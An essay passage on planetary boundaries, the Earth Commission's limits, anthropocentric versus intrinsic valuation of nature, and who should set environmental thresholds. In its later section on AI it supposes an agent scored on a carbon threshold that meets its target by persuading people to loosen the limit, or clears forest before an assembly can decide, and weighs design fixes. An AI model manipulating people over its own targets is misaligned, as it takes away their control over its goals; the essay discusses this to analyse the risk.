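Rockström and others tried to get planetary boundaries into the agreements that followed the 2012 Rio conference, but governments left them out. Biermann and Kim write that governments, especially those of poorer countries, would not accept the boundaries as a higher priority than the other Sustainable Development Goals. They warn of a world in which humanity's operating space is "decided by professors, not by the people".

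The scientists who developed the framework deny that they are deciding anything, and their 2015 revision states that it "does not dictate how societies should develop". Åsa Persson, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, and Jonathan Pickering have defended the framework as the start of a dialogue in which experts help to formulate boundaries and societies negotiate targets. The Earth Commission likewise calls its limits a proposal for debate. An advisory committee of Future Earth, the research network that hosts the Commission, chose its members after an open call for nominations. About a third of the members were based in developing countries when Biermann and Kim wrote, but the two still objected that the Commission had no mandate from the United Nations. They would leave global targets to bodies such as treaty conferences, where poorer countries have a vote.

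Treaty conferences have a better claim to speak for the world, but they don't necessarily protect its most vulnerable people. Governments agreed to the 2°C limit at one such conference, and Biermann and Kim acknowledge that low-lying island nations see that much warming as a threat to their survival. Future generations have no vote, and a government's vote doesn't always reflect what its people want. By the doughnut's measure, 71 per cent of people live under autocratic governments.

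Someone who gave an AI one of the scientists' proposed limits as its goal would turn that proposal into a rule, and that person might be an engineer who had never read the debate about it.

### Nature that people no longer need

Biermann and Kim also call planetary boundaries "unapologetically anthropocentric", because scientists chose the processes and the levels with human development in mind. The usual rules for sharing the boundaries are human-centred too, and leave other species whatever the boundaries stop people from using. *Allocation and characterisation factors for absolute environmental sustainability assessment*, which divides the boundaries among economic sectors, starts with an equal share for every person and describes a just allocation as "always human-centric".

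The objection is that a limit of this kind protects nature only while people need it. Suppose a wetland cleans a town's water. A treatment plant would cost $10 million a year, and draining the wetland for housing would bring in $6 million a year, so a planner who cares only about people keeps the wetland. If an AI designs a plant that costs $2 million a year, the same planner drains the wetland, even though the frogs living there need it as much as before.

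The Earth Commission's limits for the living world are partly open to this objection. One limit is that largely intact nature should cover at least 50 to 60 per cent of the land, compared with 45 to 50 per cent now. According to *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, the exact figure depends strongly on what people need from nature, such as how much carbon it has to absorb. If machines could remove that carbon cheaply, one of the main reasons for the figure would disappear. But the limit is also meant to prevent extinctions, which machines can't do.

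In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who destroys every plant and animal he can before he dies. There is no one else left for him to harm, but many people still think he does something wrong. This suggests that they value nature for more than its usefulness to people.

Another philosopher, Bryan Norton, thought such disagreements made little difference in practice. His convergence hypothesis, set out in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), holds that people who value nature for humanity's sake and people who value it for its own sake will support largely the same policies. This depends on the first group taking a broad, long-term view of human interests that includes future generations and the way wild places shape what people care about.

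The Earth Commission's work gives the hypothesis some support, since most of its limits are the same whether the aim is to protect ecosystems or the people who depend on them.

Critics reply that the two sides disagree about species with no known use, such as a beetle that lives only in a valley where people want to build a dam. Norton's side can answer that nobody knows which species will turn out to matter, so caution favours saving the beetle. That is a good reason to hesitate over the dam, but probably not to give it up if the town badly needs the power. Katie McShane raised a different objection in 2007, arguing that even if the two sides support the same policies, it matters whether people love nature or only use it, because ethics is also about how to feel. The reason behind an AI's policy matters even to someone who cares only about results, because it determines what the system does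 when circumstances change.

It has been reasonable to expect convergence while people have depended on ecosystems they couldn't replace. Each time a machine takes over a service that an ecosystem provided, the two sides have one less reason to agree, so the hypothesis is weakest for the most capable agents. Its defenders can still argue that people want wild nature to exist and that no machine can replace it. But this protects nature only as long as people want it, and a capable agent might be able to change what they want.

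### The Earth Commission's test for other species

The Earth Commission has a criterion called interspecies justice, which aims to protect other species and ecosystems as well as people, and rejects the idea that humans are exceptional. The Commission found no earlier attempt to make this criterion measurable, so it combined it with the stability of the Earth system, because it reasoned that an unstable planet harms other species too. As a result, any limit that keeps the planet stable meets the criterion almost by definition. The Commission's test for significant harm provides no separate check on harm to other species, because it counts only harm to people.

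Some of the safe limits fit the needs of other species. The rule that people should alter a river's monthly flow by no more than 20 per cent comes partly from studies of what native fish can tolerate. The climate limit is much less protective. At 1.5°C of warming, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects coral reefs to decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent. The Commission acknowledges that its safe limits may not protect every species, and says the limits should supplement rather than replace local efforts to save endangered ones.

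As an example of interspecies justice, Joyeeta Gupta told Mongabay India that natural green cover should take up 20 to 25 per cent of every square kilometre in cities, because bees and other insects can't travel for kilometres. The 2023 assessment extends this limit to farmland and justifies it by what the habitat does for people, including pollination, pest control and cleaner water. The distance insects can fly matters there because they have to reach the crops. The same limit therefore benefits both bees and farmers, as Norton would expect. The Commission didn't work out how much land bees need for their own sake, which somebody would have to do if farmers stopped needing them.

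Protecting other species can also hurt people. The Commission warns that policies for interspecies justice may cut poor people off from resources they rely on, but it doesn't say how to weigh those people's needs against the protection of other species. It stresses that its limit on natural land would not require anyone to leave, since people can live on that land and use it sustainably.

The limits also do not cover the treatment of individual animals. The world could stay within all of them while billions of chickens lived in cages, as long as the farms used little land and caused little pollution.

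### Limits that people set for themselves

Letting people set their own limits is one way to answer the complaint about distant experts. In 2020 Amsterdam published a doughnut for the city, which covers how residents and local nature are doing and how the city affects people and nature elsewhere. For life within the city, the doughnut mostly compares official statistics with targets that Amsterdam had already adopted. Elected politicians had therefore approved many of the thresholds, and voters could remove those politicians. The city also decided to halve its use of new raw materials by 2030.

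Local limits work best for local problems. Biermann and Kim describe a study that set a safe operating space for a dry region of western China but left out the climate because the region can't manage it alone. Local officials apparently liked the study but didn't build it into policy. Another study found that half the environmental impact of what Swiss residents consume occurs abroad, so a limit on damage within Switzerland could encourage the country to move that damage abroad. Amsterdam can decide how clean its canals should be, but it can't fairly set its carbon allowance alone because every tonne it uses leaves less for everyone else.

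Citizens' assemblies have mostly discussed how to reach targets that governments had already set. In 2019, the French government asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut emissions fairly by at least 40 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030, and they made 149 proposals by the time they finished in 2020. An Irish assembly on biodiversity loss went further in 2023 and recommended a referendum on giving nature rights in the constitution.

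Assemblies still consist of people, so someone has to speak for other species. One model is New Zealand's law, which since 2017 has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person with two guardians, one from the government and one from the Māori tribes connected to the river. Such a guardian could argue for the beetle in the valley even if nobody needed it.

### An AI that expects its limits to change

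An AI that treats thresholds as open to revision has to accept new numbers and leave people free to choose them. An agent rewarded for meeting a threshold has a strong incentive to influence any debate about changing it. Carbon dioxide, for example, is now at 426 parts per million, 76 above the boundary. An agent scored on that distance might spend decades bringing the concentration down, or it might meet the target immediately by persuading people to raise the boundary to 450.

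Designers could keep the agent out of that debate, or adjust its score after each revision so that it neither gains nor loses from the change. The adjustment would remove the agent's reason to campaign for a looser limit. It would also give the agent no reason to care whether people could still revise the limit, so people would have to protect that ability themselves.

The agent should also avoid actions that settle the question in advance. For example, an assembly might decide next year to protect 85 per cent of a region's forest instead of 75. If the agent clears the forest down to 75 per cent this year, the assembly can still vote for 85, but the trees will take decades to grow back.

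Changing the threshold may not be enough, because designers' other choices also determine what an agent does. Chapman and colleagues discuss a learning agent that sets fishing quotas. Its reward is the size of the catch, and it observes only the number of fish in one stock. It would have learned a different policy if its designers had included the rest of the ecosystem or let it close parts of the sea at certain times. If the public could change only the quota target, it would have no say in these design choices.

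Chapman and colleagues describe these choices as a form of power because they shape what people come to accept as the facts of the problem. They worry that technology companies will acquire this power, since these companies already hold much of the environmental data and build many of the tools for analysing it. If the fish stock collapsed, it would be hard to say who was responsible. A court might ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm, which would be hard to show when nobody can explain why the agent chose its quotas.

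Revising the limits also carries a risk for other species. If people may change a limit only when the human need behind it changes, the area of natural land it protects could shrink each time a machine replaced one of nature's services. An agent that treated the present limit as fixed would protect a wetland better than one that kept reassessing its use to people. Letting guardians argue for nature in its own right would reduce this risk, though they might not succeed.

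### Are visible numbers a gain?

A good reason to put these conflicts into numbers is that they otherwise stay hidden. A government that approves a coal plant accepts some harm to people elsewhere, usually without saying how much. A stated limit gives those people something to cite. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in a case brought by a group of older women. Weber and colleagues note that the country's failure to quantify a national carbon budget was central to the court's argument.

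They also note that the court was unaware of the mismatch between climate science and national accounts, which can remove about half of the global budget for 1.5°C. A number can therefore be public and decisive in court even though almost nobody involved knows what it includes. Dekker and colleagues warn that people who use fair-share calculations without seeing the choices behind them may get confused or pick the result they like.

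A visible threshold is also of little use to people who can't change it. A herder may know exactly which limit led to the loss of his land and still have nobody to appeal to. For him, the threshold is better than a hidden trade-off only if someone will hear his objection.

On balance, I would rather have the numbers, because people can challenge a stated limit more easily than an unstated one, but a single figure is a poor way to publish them. An American allowance of 5.2 billion tonnes looks like a finding when it is published alone. Listing it with the alternatives of 15.6 billion and minus 151 billion, and the rule behind each, makes it clear that someone chose the rule. An AI could draw up that comparison for any limit scientists propose, as long as people choose among the rules.
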